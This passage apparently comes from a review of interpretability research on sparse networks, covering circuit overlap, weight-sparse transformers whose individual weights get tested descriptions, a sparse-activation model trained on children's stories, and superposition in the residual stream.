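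Overlap can rise because circuits shrink, even if no neuron gains a new function. Suppose two circuits of 100 neurons share 10, an overlap of 0.05. If sparser training reduces each circuit to 20 neurons but keeps the same 10 in common, the overlap rises to 0.33. Checking what activates the shared neurons would help to determine whether they gained functions or the circuits only shrank.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines single weights instead. The researchers set one weight to zero, and a language model wrote a short rule describing where this changed the predictions. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the original performance returned. In two sparse models, about 15 and 10 per cent of the nonzero weights had a rule that still worked on new text. In a dense model with the same architecture as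 the second, the figure was 1.5 per cent.

Sparse weights are therefore easier to describe, though most still fail this test. The result is also weak evidence about whole units, because one unit may have several outgoing weights, each with a clear rule, that carry its signal to very different places.

The conditions for these models differed somewhat from those of the digit experiments. Gao and colleagues fixed the number of nonzero weights instead of penalising them. They also kept at least four nonzero weights for every neuron to reduce the number of dead neurons, and allowed only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero. Some of the improvement could come from this limit on activations, although they found that too strict a limit worsened the trade-off between performance and interpretability.

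### Training with few active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited only the activations. They trained a small language model with five layers of 8,192 neurons each on children's stories. In each layer, only the eight strongest neurons could be active for any token.

They measured how interpretable the neurons were by asking another language model to describe what activated each one and then use the description to pick out new examples. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 66.7 per cent for an equally wide model without the limit, so having more neurons was not enough to separate the features. This agrees with the toy experiments of Jermyn and colleagues, in which units could stay mixed even when the network had ample room.

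The researchers then trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed the functions of about 150 sparse neurons. This shows that superposition can arise when a layer has to compress many separate features, but the training setup determined which features the dense layer had to keep. A dense model trained directly on the stories might have learned fewer, broader features instead, as Cammarata's small image classifiers did.

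Even if every neuron in a model responds to a single feature, the model can have superposition elsewhere. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. In the model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, this list has only 256 entries, but each layer has 8,192 neurons, so the neurons' output directions must overlap.

Linsefors expects the same division in typical large models, with compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One argument is that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. Another is that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, because errors from overlapping signals in the stream would add to errors from overlapping features in the neurons. If this is right, a neuron that serves many tasks is more likely to detect something the tasks have in common than to store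 unrelated features for lack of room.
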